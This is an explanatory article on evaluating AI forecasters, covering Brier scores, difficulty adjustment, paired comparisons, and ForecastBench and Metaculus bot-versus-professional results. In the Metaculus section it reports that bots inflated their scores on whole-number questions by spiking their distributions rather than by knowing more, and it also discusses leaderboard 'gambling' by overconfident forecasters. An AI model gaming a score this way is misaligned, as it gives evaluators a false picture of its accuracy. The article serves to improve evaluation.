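# Adjusting for question difficulty and changing conditions when scoring AI forecasters

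## What a Brier score measures, and why it depends on the questions

Forecast evaluation measures how closely forecasts matched what later happened. Much of its mathematics comes from meteorology, and researchers now apply it to forecasts of elections, wars, share prices and epidemics. Since about 2023 they have also used it to score forecasts by large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports that GPT-4 working alone did worse than human experts in 2023, and that by 2024 systems that could look up news came close to the accuracy of a human crowd. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute judged in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that the best models probably matched superforecasters, people with the best records in earlier forecasting tournaments.

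A forecaster's Brier score depends on both their skill and how predictable the questions were. A mediocre forecaster with easy questions can score better than an excellent one with hard questions.

### Scoring a probability

A probabilistic forecast on a yes-or-no question is a number p between 0 and 1, the forecaster's probability that the answer will be yes. One typical question on the forecasting platform Metaculus was whether OpenAI would file for a stock market listing before 15 March 2026. A single outcome cannot prove a forecast wrong unless the forecast was exactly 0 or 1. A 70% forecast may have been sensible even if the event didn't happen, so evaluators average over many questions.

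The usual average is the Brier score, which Glenn Brier introduced in 1950. Write o = 1 if the answer was yes and o = 0 if it was no. Then

Brier score = average of (p − o)² over all questions.

Lower Brier scores are better. A forecast of 80% scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the event happens and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it does not. Perfect foresight scores 0, certainty in the wrong answer scores 1, and a forecaster who always answers 50% scores 0.25. *Foresight Arena* (2026) notes that picking probabilities at random scores worse, about 0.333. Some papers add the squared errors for "yes" and "no", which doubles every figure. *Weighted Brier score decompositions for topically heterogenous forecasting tournaments* (Merkle and Hartman, 2018) uses that scale.

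The main alternative is the logarithmic score, the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. Here higher is better and 0 is perfect. An 80% forecast scores ln 0.8 = −0.22 if the event happens and ln 0.2 = −1.61 if it does not. The two scores differ most near certainty. If one forecaster gives an event 99%, another gives it 99.9%, and it does not happen, their Brier scores are nearly the same, 0.980 and 0.998, but their logarithmic scores are −4.6 and −6.9. A forecaster who said 100% would get minus infinity. Metaculus ranks AI models by differences in logarithmic scores, so its rankings penalize overconfidence more than Brier scores would.

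Both are proper scoring rules, meaning that a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the probability he or she believes. For the Brier score this takes one line of algebra. If the forecaster believes the probability is q and reports f, the expected score is

q(1 − f)² + (1 − q)f² = (f − q)² + q(1 − q).

The report f appears only in the first term on the right, which is zero when f = q. A forecaster who believes the probability is 70% has an expected Brier score of 0.21 if they report it honestly, 0.25 if they exaggerate to 90%, and 0.30 if they exaggerate to 100%. The expected logarithmic score also worsens, from −0.61 for the honest report to −0.76 for a report of 90%.

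Several other measures don't reward honest forecasts the way the Brier score does. Under absolute error, a forecaster who believes an event is 70% likely has an expected error of 0.42 if they report 70% but only 0.30 if they report 100%, so they score better by rounding every forecast to 0% or 100%. Accuracy, the share of questions on which the forecaster put more than 50% on the correct outcome, gives the same credit for 51% as for 99%.

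*Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret* (Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds, March 2026) proposed the Brier Index because squared probabilities mean little to most readers. The index equals 100 × (1 − √Brier score), so a forecaster who always says 50% gets 50 and a perfect forecaster gets 100. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) points out that the square root is taken after the Brier scores are averaged. The index therefore ranks forecasters exactly as their average Brier scores do. Its creators at first called it strictly proper, but a reader objected that on a single question it reduces to absolute error, and the Forecasting Research Institute conceded the mistake.

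Propriety also guarantees only that honest probabilities get the best expected score, while prizes and headlines go to whoever comes first. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) quotes the winner of a 2022 contest, who admitted shaping their answers to maximise the chance of winning rather than the accuracy of each one. Wrongly resolved questions can also reward forecasters for misreporting their beliefs. When the forecasting company FutureSearch checked its automatic resolver against 100 questions that an expert had settled by hand, it found four errors. At that error rate, a forecaster who knows for certain that an event will happen gets the best expected score by reporting 96%.

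### The base rate sets the scale

A forecaster cannot remove the leftover term q(1 − q) in the algebra above by reporting honestly. Suppose a forecaster knows only a question's base rate b (the share of questions of that kind that resolve "yes") and reports b. The expected Brier score is then b(1 − b).

| Base rate | Expected Brier score | Expected logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | −0.69 |
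| 30% | 0.21 | −0.61 |
| 10% | 0.09 | −0.33 |
| 5% | 0.0475 | −0.20 |
| 1% | 0.0099 | −0.06 |

These Brier scores vary by a factor of 25, though none of them requires any insight into the individual questions. In the 2024 results of ForecastBench, a leading benchmark, superforecasters had a Brier score of 0.096. Anyone could match that by answering 11% every time on a set of questions of which 11% resolve "yes".

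The problem gets worse when a test mixes questions with different base rates. Paleka and colleagues imagine 50 questions with a base rate of 50% and 50 about rare events with a base rate of 5%. A forecaster who always predicts the base rate has an expected average Brier score of about 0.149. One specialist predicts every rare event perfectly, which cuts the score on those questions from 0.0475 to 0, but predicts only the base rate on the 50% questions, for an average of (0 + 0.25)/2 = 0.125. Another predicts only the base rate on the rare events but cuts the score on the 50% questions from 0.25 to 0.15. The second specialist's average is (0.0475 + 0.15)/2, or about 0.10, which is clearly better, since lower scores are better.

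On questions where "yes" and "no" are equally common, a well-calibrated forecaster can score about 0.15 by sorting the questions into two equal groups, one in which 82% resolve "yes" and one in which 18% do. This takes real skill, although the outcome the forecaster considers more likely still fails to happen almost one time in five. It improves the Brier score by about 0.10 over the 0.25 that comes from forecasting 50% on every question. Even a perfect forecaster could not improve the score that much on rare events such as earthquakes and coups, because always forecasting their base rate already leaves little error to remove.

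The size of the bias depends on the scoring rule. Under the logarithmic score, the coin-flip specialist averages −0.338 on the same test and the seer of rare events averages −0.347. The specialist is still ahead, but the gap has almost closed. Someone who cares mostly about rare disasters therefore has reason to look at the logarithmic score too, and a stronger reason to report rare events separately.

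Real data show the same dependence on the mix of questions. In *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, Li, Li and Cong (2026) gave six language models 3,000 resolved questions from Polymarket, a real-money prediction market, and did not let them search for news. On questions that resolved after the Claude models' assumed training cutoff, a constant forecast at the base rate scored 0.216, and four Claude models from 2025 scored between 0.183 and 0.192. Most of what makes the models' scores look respectable could therefore be achieved without distinguishing between questions. For this reason, evaluators often report a skill score, the proportional improvement over a reference forecast such as the base rate.

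Scores also varied far more by subject than by Claude model. Claude Opus 4.1 scored 0.102 on geopolitics and 0.205 on sports, while the largest gap between any two Claude models that Li and colleagues compared on identical questions was 0.009. But the geopolitics score comes from only 34 questions, and geopolitics was Claude Opus 4.6's worst category, at 0.229, so these results don't show that geopolitics is easy for language models in general.

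### Murphy's decomposition

In 1973 Allan Murphy showed how to split an average Brier score into three parts:

Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty.

Computing them starts with grouping the forecasts that gave the same probability. Reliability is the squared gap between that probability and the share of the group that resolved "yes", averaged across groups and weighted by group size. Despite the name, a high value is bad because it means the stated probabilities were off. Resolution is the squared gap between each group's share of "yes" and the overall share, averaged in the same way. It is large when a forecaster has separated the questions that will resolve "yes" from those that will not. Uncertainty is b(1 − b), where b is now the overall share of "yes" in the test.

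An example from Paleka and colleagues illustrates the parts of the score. A hundred cardinals enter a conclave, and forecasters estimate each one's chance of becoming pope. That makes 100 questions, only one of which resolves "yes". One forecaster gives every cardinal 1%. A better-informed forecaster gives 10% to each of five front-runners, including the eventual pope, and 0.5% to each of the other 95.

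| | Reliability | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% for everyone | 0 | 0 | 0.0099 | 0.0099 |
| Five front-runners | 0.0005 | 0.0019 | 0.0099 | 0.0085 |

The first forecaster is perfectly calibrated but provides no information. The second looks miscalibrated because the forecast for front-runners was one in ten and one in five became pope, but the gain in resolution outweighs the calibration error. The second forecaster's Brier score is better by only 0.0014, a difference too small to notice on most leaderboards.

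Uncertainty is a property of the questions, so it is the same for everyone who answers them. Merkle and Hartman describe it as a feature of the forecasting environment. Reliability and resolution depend mostly on the forecaster, but resolution can never exceed uncertainty, so a set of questions that mostly resolve the same way limits how much resolution anyone can achieve.

Subtracting the uncertainty term and comparing what remains works tolerably for a weather service that asks every day whether it will rain. It works badly for a test that mixes wars with interest rates, because the overall share of "yes" answers then has no clear meaning. Merkle and Hartman wrote their paper largely to deal with this problem. For example, a test might have 50 questions with a 5% chance of "yes" and 50 with a 95% chance. All of them are easy, and a forecaster who knows the two base rates expects a score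 of 0.0475. But half of all the answers are "yes", so the uncertainty term is 0.25, the same as for a test made of coin flips. The formula counts the difference, 0.2025, as the forecaster's resolution. Rewording the second 50 questions so that "yes" becomes "no" would cut the uncertainty term to 0.0475 and the resolution to zero without changing anybody's Brier score.

### Three meanings of difficulty

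The base rate of a whole test is a poor guide to how hard its questions were, partly because people mean different things by a "hard" question.

Difficulty may mean uncertainty that nobody could remove. On a fair coin toss, even the best possible forecaster has an expected Brier score of 0.25. On a real question, the best achievable expected score is q(1 − q), where q is the best probability anyone could have reached with the information available that day. This score usually falls as the deadline approaches and news comes in. Nobody observes q, so evaluators can only approximate this kind of difficulty.

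Evaluators can observe only forecasters' errors after the outcome is known. Suppose all forecasters give an event a 5% chance. If it does not happen, each scores 0.0025. If it does, each scores 0.9025, which is 361 times as much, even though the question and the forecasts are the same. Observed error therefore mixes difficulty with luck. It also depends on who is answering. On a question about an obscure court case, for example, the public may make large errors and lawyers small ones. Statistical adjustments still rely on observed error, and in that context "question difficulty" means the error that a given group of forecasters makes on a question. The difficulty-adjusted Brier score subtracts an estimate of this error. Luck averages out over many independent questions, but much more slowly when one election or war decides dozens of questions together.

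A question can also be hard in the way an exam question is, so that good and bad forecasters give different answers. The term for this is discrimination, and item response models estimate it for each question. It need not go along with large errors. When everyone gives 50% to a coin toss, the average error is high and the result says nothing about who is the better forecaster. Now take a question on which the well-informed give 90%, the rest give 50%, and the answer is yes. The well-informed score 0.01 and the rest 0.25. If the two groups are equally large, the average is 0.13, about half the error of the coin toss, and yet the question separates the groups clearly. (Merkle and Hartman use "discrimination" for what Murphy's formula calls resolution, which is a property of a forecaster rather than of a question.)

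### ForecastBench and FutureEval

ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, is one of two standing evaluations that supply much of the current evidence on AI forecasters. Karger, Chen and colleagues (2024) designed it to ask only about events that have not happened yet. Its dataset questions, such as whether the number of protests in Niger will rise by at least 10%, come from templates and data series. Its market questions come from prediction markets and forecasting platforms such as Polymarket and Metaculus. Epoch AI explains that the leaderboard shows a difficulty-adjusted score on the Brier Index scale.

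Metaculus' FutureEval platform runs the major AI models with one fixed prompt on most of its open questions, and it also holds tournaments in which developers enter their own forecasting bots for prize money (Metaculus, *FutureEval*, 2026). A team of professional forecasters answers some of the tournament questions for comparison. In the latest season, the professionals scored 0.26 points per question higher than a team of the ten best bots, a lead far too small to distinguish from chance (Wilson, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, 2026).

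### Brier scores from different papers

Brier scores from different question sets are not directly comparable, as Lu (2025) warns in *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters*. Lu tested twelve language models on 334 Metaculus questions, and the best of them, OpenAI's o3, scored 0.135. Lu then sets this score beside two human crowd scores from other papers: 0.149, from a 2024 study by Halawi and colleagues, and 0.121, from members of the general public in ForecastBench's 2024 survey. So o3 scored better than one crowd and worse than the other, but the three scores come from three different sets of questions. The ForecastBench crowd may have been more skilled than the other crowd, or it may have had easier questions, and we can't tell which from the average scores alone.

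More recently, FutureSearch measured Brier scores of 0.134 for Google's Gemini 3 Pro and 0.149 for OpenAI's GPT-5 on a set of automatically generated questions. Compared with Lu's figure, these scores make Gemini 3 Pro look no better than o3 and GPT-5 look worse than o3, OpenAI's earlier model, probably because FutureSearch's questions were harder.

*Foresight Arena* has a table of Brier scores, including 0.136 for the best language model on ForecastBench without access to a crowd's forecast and 0.122 with it. The paper uses the table only to choose realistic magnitudes for a simulation, and the table is good enough for that. But both *Foresight Arena* and *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* credit the ForecastBench figures to Zou and colleagues, who did not write the ForecastBench paper. A reader who followed the citation to find out what the questions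 were would reach the wrong paper.

Sometimes the scores being compared are different statistics. Lu reports a score of 0.0225 for expert forecasters and 0.135 for o3, but the first is the experts' median over 157 questions and the second appears to be an average. The experts' average was 0.157, worse than o3's. A few bad misses barely affect a median, but they can make up much of an average because the errors are squared. Comparing the averages still proves little, because the experts answered fewer than half of the questions that o3 did. On a smaller second set, the experts had the better average, with 0.122 on 41 questions against o3's 0.138 on 130.

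Scores described as Brier scores are also not always calculated the same way. Epoch AI's *BTF-3* page describes a score "on the Brier scale" that pools ordinary Brier scores from 1,515 yes-or-no questions with a different measure for 392 numeric ones. Other authors use the doubled scale, and ForecastBench now publishes adjusted scores, whereas its first paper gave raw ones.

The same group of people can have very different Brier scores on different questions within one benchmark. *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)*, published by Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, puts the superforecasters' score on market questions at roughly 0.039. Their overall score was 0.086 in March 2026, and the leaderboard weights market and dataset questions equally, so they must have scored about 0.13 or a little more on the dataset questions. A study that used only the market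 questions would have given them a Brier score less than a third as high as a study that used only the dataset questions.

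## Comparing forecasters on the same questions

The simplest way to keep question difficulty from affecting a comparison is to give all the forecasters the same questions at the same time, which is called a matched comparison. Evaluators who can arrange one should do so before trying statistical adjustment, because it doesn't require an estimate of how hard each question was.

### How the difficulty cancels

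Forecaster A's score on a question is the sum of A's usual error, an amount that the question adds to everyone's error, and a remainder specific to A's answer. Forecaster B's score includes the same amount for the question, so subtracting one score from the other removes it. The average of these differences across questions estimates how much better one forecaster is than the other.

For the Brier score, the algebra of honest reporting gives the same result. If q is the best probability anyone could have reached, A's expected score is (pA − q)² + q(1 − q) and B's is (pB − q)² + q(1 − q). The difference is

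(pA − q)² − (pB − q)²,

and the error that nobody could avoid, q(1 − q), drops out.

Pairing also removes much of the luck. Suppose A gives an event 5% and B gives it 10%. If it doesn't happen, they score 0.0025 and 0.01, and A is ahead by 0.0075. If it does happen, they score 0.9025 and 0.81, and B is ahead by 0.0925. The outcome changes each forecaster's own score by 0.8 or more but changes the difference between them by only 0.1. In general, the difference on one question has a standard deviation (its typical spread) of 2 × |pA − pB| × √(q(1 − q)), where q is the event's true probability. When two forecasters agree, the difference is zero whatever happens, so luck affects the comparison only on questions where they disagree.

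Comparing forecasters on the same questions doesn't remove differences in what they know about. If A follows sport and B follows politics, A will probably score better on a set of mostly sports questions. The result holds for the kinds of questions in the set and the kind of period in which they resolved.

### What else has to match

For a fair comparison, forecasts on the same question must be made on the same date, with the same time left to run. If an event has a 20% chance of happening within two months, at a steady rate, an ideal forecaster who answers on the first day has an expected Brier score of 0.16. If a month passes without the event, the chance falls to about 11%, and an ideal forecaster who answers then has an expected score of about 0.09. The later forecaster's expected score is lower, and so better, by about 0.07, several times the usual gap between two good forecasters.

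Both sides also need the same information. A model that finds the human crowd's forecast online can match the crowd by copying it, as Paleka and colleagues warn, and the comparison is then a poor test of the model's own ability. Freedom to update also affects the comparison, because some platforms average a forecaster's score over the whole life of a question, which favours people who revise their forecasts every day. Scoring only the forecasts that stand at one agreed moment removes most of that advantage.

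Finally, evaluators should compare teams of the same size that combine their forecasts in the same way. The median of ten forecasts is usually more accurate than most of the ten, so an evaluator who compares ten people's median with one model's single answer credits the people with a gain that comes from combining forecasts.

### How many questions it takes

The number of independent questions needed to detect a true gap g is about

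n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (s/g)²,

where s is the standard deviation of the paired differences. The 1.96 comes from the usual 5% significance level. The 0.84 comes from 80% power, meaning that the test will detect a real gap of that size four times out of five.

Suppose s is 0.10, the value the earlier formula gives for two forecasters who differ by ten percentage points on questions with a 50% chance of either outcome. Detecting a Brier gap of 0.01 then takes 7.84 × 100 = 784 questions, and halving the gap quadruples that number. Gaps this small are common. The Claude models that Li and colleagues tested differed by at most 0.009 on identical questions.

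If the forecasters answered separate sets of questions, the same test would need about 9,800 questions for each of them. This assumes that each forecaster's scores have a standard deviation of 0.25 and that their scores on the same questions have a correlation of 0.92, which together give the standard deviation of 0.10 for the paired differences. The reduction from pairing depends on the correlation, and there would be none if the scores were uncorrelated.

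Miller's *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends that language-model tests in general compare models by their score differences on each question, and that developers publish the standard errors of those differences along with the scores. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), Wang (2025) found that paired analysis can be several times more powerful than comparing averages.

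### Questions that share an event

The figure of 784 assumes that each question provides separate evidence, which fails when one election or war decides many questions together.

Statisticians account for correlation within groups of questions using the design effect, the factor by which grouping raises the number of questions needed. For groups of m questions, it equals 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where ρ is the correlation between paired differences within a group. With 20 questions per group and a correlation of 0.2, the design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.2 = 4.8.

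| Brier gap to detect | Independent questions | Questions in groups of 20, correlation 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 196 | about 940 |
| 0.01 | 784 | about 3,760 |
| 0.005 | 3,136 | about 15,050 |

Writing more questions about the same events soon stops helping. At a correlation of 0.2, a group of questions about the same event is never worth more than 1/0.2 = 5 independent questions. Detecting a gap of 0.01 would therefore take at least 157 separate events, and a benchmark with thousands of questions about 50 events would fall well short.

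The formula uses the correlation between score differences, which can be much lower than the correlation between outcomes. If A and B gave the election the same odds and drew the same conclusions from it, its result affects their scores equally and cancels out of the differences. If A was sure of the winner and B was not, the result shifts the whole group of differences in one direction.

Evaluators rarely know this correlation beforehand, but once the questions have resolved they can estimate the uncertainty with a bootstrap. They list the events, draw the same number at random with replacement, keep every question from each event drawn, and calculate the average paired difference. After several thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of these averages gives a confidence interval. Drawing single questions instead of events would treat 20 questions about one election as 20 independent pieces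 of evidence and make the interval too narrow. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, includes a bootstrap that draws whole events.

Some questions share a period rather than an event. The answers to fifty questions about whether different share prices will rise over the same fortnight depend heavily on the overall market, so the evaluator should draw whole forecasting rounds. Either method needs a reasonable number of groups. With only five rounds, the bootstrap's intervals are usually too narrow.

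Ignoring such problems can cause large errors. Messing (2026) found that typical language-model evaluations report standard errors 40 to 60% too small. If the estimates are roughly normally distributed, a reported 95% interval then contains the true value only about 57 to 76% of the time.

### Betting on one scenario

Correlated questions also let a worse forecaster top a leaderboard. Paleka and colleagues give an example in which the flip of a hidden fair coin determines whether a long series of later flips will come up heads two-thirds or one-third of the time. Nobody sees the hidden coin, so the honest forecast of heads is 50% for every later flip. A gambler assumes that the later flips favour heads and forecasts 67% for each one.

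The paper uses the logarithmic score, but the Brier score gives the same ranking:

| | Hidden coin favours heads | Hidden coin favours tails | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest forecaster, 50% | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| Gambler on heads, 67% | 0.222 | 0.333 | 0.278 |
| Gambler on tails, 33% | 0.333 | 0.222 | 0.278 |

Both gamblers have worse expected scores than the honest forecaster, yet over a long series one of them will almost certainly finish first. A question-by-question significance test would greatly overstate the evidence for that gambler, because all the questions depend on the same hidden coin and so amount to only one observation. After 1,000 flips, the test would show the gambler ahead of the honest forecaster by about 0.028, with a standard error of 0.005.

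For example, suppose a forecaster in September 2024 is answering questions about American policy in 2025. An honest forecaster averages over the two possible winners of the presidential election, while a gambler answers as if one of them had already won. Paleka and colleagues consider it unclear whether language models gamble this way, since their answers to related questions often contradict each other. Even without deliberate gambling, if many overconfident models lean in different directions, some will lean the right way, and the top-ranked model will probably look better than it is.

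Testing over several separate periods helps. Both the forecast dates and the resolution dates must change, so that the same election isn't still undecided in every test. In the coin example, a gambler can expect to beat the honest forecaster over three periods only by guessing all three hidden coins correctly, which has a one in eight chance. Among 100 gamblers, about 12 would still guess all three, so a leaderboard with many forecasters needs more periods than a comparison of two.

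### Metaculus's contests between professionals and bots

Metaculus's bot tournaments include the best-known series of comparisons between people and AI systems on the same questions. Metaculus chooses its Pro Forecasters, or Pros, for their excellent records on the platform and their clear explanations of their reasoning.

*Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (Wilson, 2026) describes a tournament in the spring 2026 season with 173 bots and 297 scored questions. Ten Pros answered 99 of the same questions, which Metaculus sampled at random from each week's list, subject to some scheduling constraints. The sample had 63 yes-or-no questions, 27 numeric questions and 9 multiple-choice questions.

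Metaculus chose its bot team by ranking the bots on the questions that the Pros did not answer and taking the top ten. The best ten of 173 bots on any set of questions will have been partly lucky on that set, so choosing them on other questions stops their luck on individual questions from carrying over into the contest. This gives less protection against lucky bets on one scenario, because both sets of questions resolved in the same months and a single event could affect both. Choosing the team from the previous season's results would address that too.

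Metaculus combined each team's forecasts by taking the median on yes-or-no questions, the median rescaled to sum to 100% on multiple-choice questions, and the average distribution on numeric ones. It scored the forecasts that stood when each question closed. The Pros had three days per question and the bots had only the last hour and a half, so a Pro who didn't revise an early answer was working from older news than the bots. But the Pros could see and discuss one another's forecasts. Metaculus hid the Pros' forecasts from the bots so the bots couldn't copy them.

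Differences in how forecasters enter their forecasts can make a comparison unfair, even on the same questions. On some numeric questions where only whole numbers were possible, bots raised their scores by submitting distributions with a spike at every whole number, which required no better knowledge of the answer. People had to enter their distributions by clicking on a screen and could not easily do the same. Metaculus changed the format of such questions when it discovered them.

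The head-to-head score on a yes-or-no question is 100 × ln(bot team's probability ÷ Pro team's probability), where each probability is the one the team gave to the actual outcome. Negative scores mean the Pros did better. An average of −20 corresponds to the bots giving the actual outcome about 18% less probability than the Pros did, for example 49% where the Pros gave 60%.

| Season | Bot team's average score | 95% interval | Significant Pro lead |
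|---|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 | yes |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 | no |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 | yes |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 | −28.63 to −11.41 | yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 | no |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −6.6 to 6.1 | no |

The summer interval is calculated from the p-value of 0.935 that Wilson reports. A p-value is the probability of a gap at least as large as the observed one if the two teams were equal. The p-value was 0.00001 on 93 questions in the second quarter of 2025, and 0.247 in spring 2026. Both are one-sided, so they count only gaps in the Pros' favour, whereas the summer figure counts gaps in either direction. If the spring p-value also counted gaps in either direction, it would be about 0.49.

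Changing the size of the bot team affected the score more than the remaining gap between bots and people. In spring, the best bot alone scored −4.51 against the Pro team, while teams of two to ten bots scored around −2. Adding many more bots made the team worse because the extra bots were weaker. In summer, a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08, although the top ten almost matched the Pros. An evaluator could therefore report a near tie or a clear human win on the same questions, depending on which bots were in the team.

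### What a gap near zero establishes

A non-significant result does not show that the two sides are equal. The spring interval includes both a Pro lead of almost 5 points and a bot lead of more than 2, but it excludes a Pro lead anywhere near the 20-point lead of the second quarter of 2025.

The interval and the number of questions imply that the differences in spring had a standard deviation of about 18 points. With 99 questions, the contest had an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of about 5 points. Detecting a true gap of 1.25 points with the same probability would take about 1,650 questions. These figures treat the questions as independent, so the real uncertainty would be larger if some of the Pro questions depended on the same events. Metaculus gave some of the bot-only questions lower weights because their outcomes were related, but it weighted all the Pro questions equally.

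The summer score is closer to zero than the spring score, but it is weaker evidence of equality because its interval is wider. To show that two forecasters are about equally good, an evaluator should decide before the test how large a gap would matter, then check whether the whole interval falls within that margin. With a margin of 5 points either way, spring would pass and summer would fail. But Metaculus did not set a margin in these reports, and after seeing the results it would be easy to choose one that gives the desired conclusion.

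The comparison also depends on how the scores are summarized. In spring, the Pros had the better score on 64% of the questions, but many of the bots' wins were larger, which brought the average difference close to zero. If both teams had been equally likely to win each question, the probability of a split this uneven would have been below 1%. Counting wins is still a poor way to measure accuracy because, unlike the average score, it can reward a forecaster for deliberately giving a slightly less accurate probability. When an event has a 10% chance, a forecaster who says 9% beats one who says 10% nine times out of ten.

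### Whether the bots improved between seasons

Forecasters in each contest answered the same questions, but every season had new ones. The change from −20.03 to −1.25 is about four times its standard error, so luck on individual questions is unlikely to explain it. A shift in the kinds of questions asked could still have helped the bots.

The change in the mix of question formats explains little of the bot team's improvement. In Metaculus's results for the second quarter of 2025, the team scored −14.8 on yes-or-no questions, −23.2 on numeric ones and −32.9 on multiple choice. The spring contest had fewer multiple-choice questions, the bots' weakest format. With the spring mix, the 2025 scores would have given the team −18.7 overall, so the change in formats accounts for just over 1 point of the 19-point improvement.

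Question format may explain more of the apparent decline before that. The two 2024 contests had only yes-or-no questions, and Metaculus introduced the other formats in 2025. The score on yes-or-no questions alone was −14.8 in the second quarter of 2025, not far from the −11.3 and −8.9 of 2024. Metaculus also suggested that the Pros had improved as they practiced working together.

It is harder to rule out that the gap shrank because the questions got easier. If everyone knows that an event is very unlikely, no forecaster can score far ahead of the others, so a season full of such questions would shrink the gap without any change in skill. The standard deviation of the score differences did fall, from about 42 points in the second quarter of 2025 to 18 in spring 2026. But the gap fell much faster, from roughly half a standard deviation to less than a tenth. Easier questions should shrink both,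 so they probably explain only part of the change, and better bots probably explain the rest.

Another check is to keep one forecaster unchanged and have it answer questions every season. Metaculus ran a simple bot based on OpenAI's GPT-4o for four seasons, and it fell from 4th of 55 in the third quarter of 2024 to 82nd of 96 in the second quarter of 2025. This suggests that its competitors improved, although ranks also depend on who enters, and Metaculus made small changes to the bot between seasons. Later methods for comparing forecasters on different sets of questions also link the sets through forecasters who answered questions from more than one.

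The change from −1.25 in spring to −0.26 in summer could easily be due to chance. Wilson gives it a p-value of 0.784, and the two contests together could not have reliably detected a change of less than about 10 points.

### Rankings of individual forecasters

Comparisons between individuals are less reliable than the team contests because there are so many of them. Six equally good models form 15 pairs, and testing each pair at the 5% level produces 0.75 false winners on average. Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, compared six models on 1,497 shared exam questions and concluded that claims about rank are sound only after correcting for both the shared questions and the number of comparisons. Holm's method, a common correction for the number of comparisons, requires the smallest of 15 p-values to be below 0.05/15,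 the next below 0.05/14, and so on.

Missing answers cause a separate problem. Wilson's spring report ranks nine of the ten Pros above every bot, but it ranks them by total score, which also rewards answering more questions. One bot, Preseen-Chestnut, had a higher average than six of the Pros but came 15th because it answered only 71 of the 99 questions. Its average may overstate its skill if it would have done badly on the questions it missed. A fair comparison with any one Pro would first check why the bot missed those questions, then use only the questions that both answered.

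The problem is much bigger in open tournaments, where people choose their own questions. A bot based on Claude 4.5 Sonnet came 33rd in the Spring 2026 Metaculus Cup. That is in the top 3% when measured against all 1,130 human entrants, but *AI forecasting in 2026* points out that 33rd is below the middle among the 54 forecasters who answered more than three-quarters of the questions. By August 2026, bots held five of the top ten places in the summer Cup, including first. De Neufville (2026) works with a company whose bot came third in the spring Cup, but in *Tetlock Among the Machines* he still likens such placings to exhibition results.

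## Scoring against a reference forecast

A matched comparison needs a second forecaster who answered the same questions, and often there isn't one. An evaluator can instead use a reference forecast, which may be a public forecast or a rule as simple as answering 30% every time. The forecaster's score relative to the reference then shows how much the forecaster improved on it.

### The Brier skill score

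The usual way to express the improvement is

Brier skill score = 1 − BS / BS_ref,

where BS is the forecaster's average Brier score and BS_ref is the reference's average on the same questions. A perfect forecaster gets 1, a forecaster no better than the reference gets 0, and a worse one gets a negative number. If the reference scores 0.20 and the forecaster scores 0.15, the skill score is 0.25, because the forecaster removed a quarter of the reference's error.

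The result depends heavily on the reference forecast. Li and colleagues tested two small open-weight Qwen models alongside the Claude models on their Polymarket questions. A constant forecast at the base rate scored 0.216 on those questions.

| Model | Brier score | Skill against 50% | Skill against the base rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.183 | 0.27 | 0.15 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.192 | 0.23 | 0.11 |
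| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.210 | 0.16 | 0.03 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.234 | 0.06 | −0.08 |

Qwen2.5-7B appears to have a little skill when the reference is 50%, yet a constant forecast at the base rate beats it.

### Possible references

*Forecast Verification*, a guide from the Australian weather and climate research centre CAWCR, lists three common reference forecasts: random chance, persistence (no change from the latest observation) and climatology (the base rate). Forecasting tournaments also use the crowd's forecast.

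A constant 50% is the easiest reference to beat. Metaculus uses it for its baseline score, which on a yes-or-no question is 100 × (ln p − ln 0.5) / ln 2, where p is the probability the forecaster gave to the actual outcome. In the bot tournament for the second quarter of 2025, Metaculus found that 80% of the yes-or-no questions resolved "no". A bot that answered 20% every time, without reading the questions, would have averaged about +28 on them. *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Mellers, Stone and colleagues, 2015) used a similar reference for 743 volunteers in a geopolitical tournament. On the doubled Brier scale, the volunteers averaged 0.30, and equal probabilities for every answer would have scored 0.53. That is a skill score of 0.43, but it doesn't show how much of the gain came from knowing that dramatic events are usually rare.

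Scoring against the pooled base rate, the share of all questions that resolved "yes", removes the advantage of generally leaning towards "no". Scoring against a separate base rate for each class of question also removes the advantage of knowing that coups are rarer than rises in share prices.

The status-quo forecast suits questions about whether something will change, but it should give a probability of change. If changes happen 10% of the time, a forecast of 0% has an expected Brier score of 0.10, while a forecast of 10% scores 0.09. For a share price, "no change" gives no probability that tomorrow's price will be slightly higher or lower, so the evaluator needs the record of past changes to estimate one. A status-quo reference is also much easier to beat in turbulent periods.

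The crowd is usually the hardest reference to beat. Atanasov and Himmelstein (2023), in *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction*, describe a score that is the difference between a forecaster's Brier score and the consensus's at the same moment. Metaculus once ranked people by a similar comparison with the crowd's median, but most had negative scores, and Metaculus reports that many found this demoralizing. Market prices can serve as a reference in the same way.

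An evaluator can also use different references for different questions. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* used the market price for ForecastBench's market questions, and a base rate for each source and type of dataset question. No language model was involved, yet only one of the four AI systems in the comparison, the paper's own, beat this reference significantly overall. On dataset questions from one round, a system called Foresight-32B had a Brier Index of 57.6. That looks respectable next to the 50 that a constant 50% earns, but the base rates scored 59.9. (The difference between the system and the base rates was not statistically significant.)

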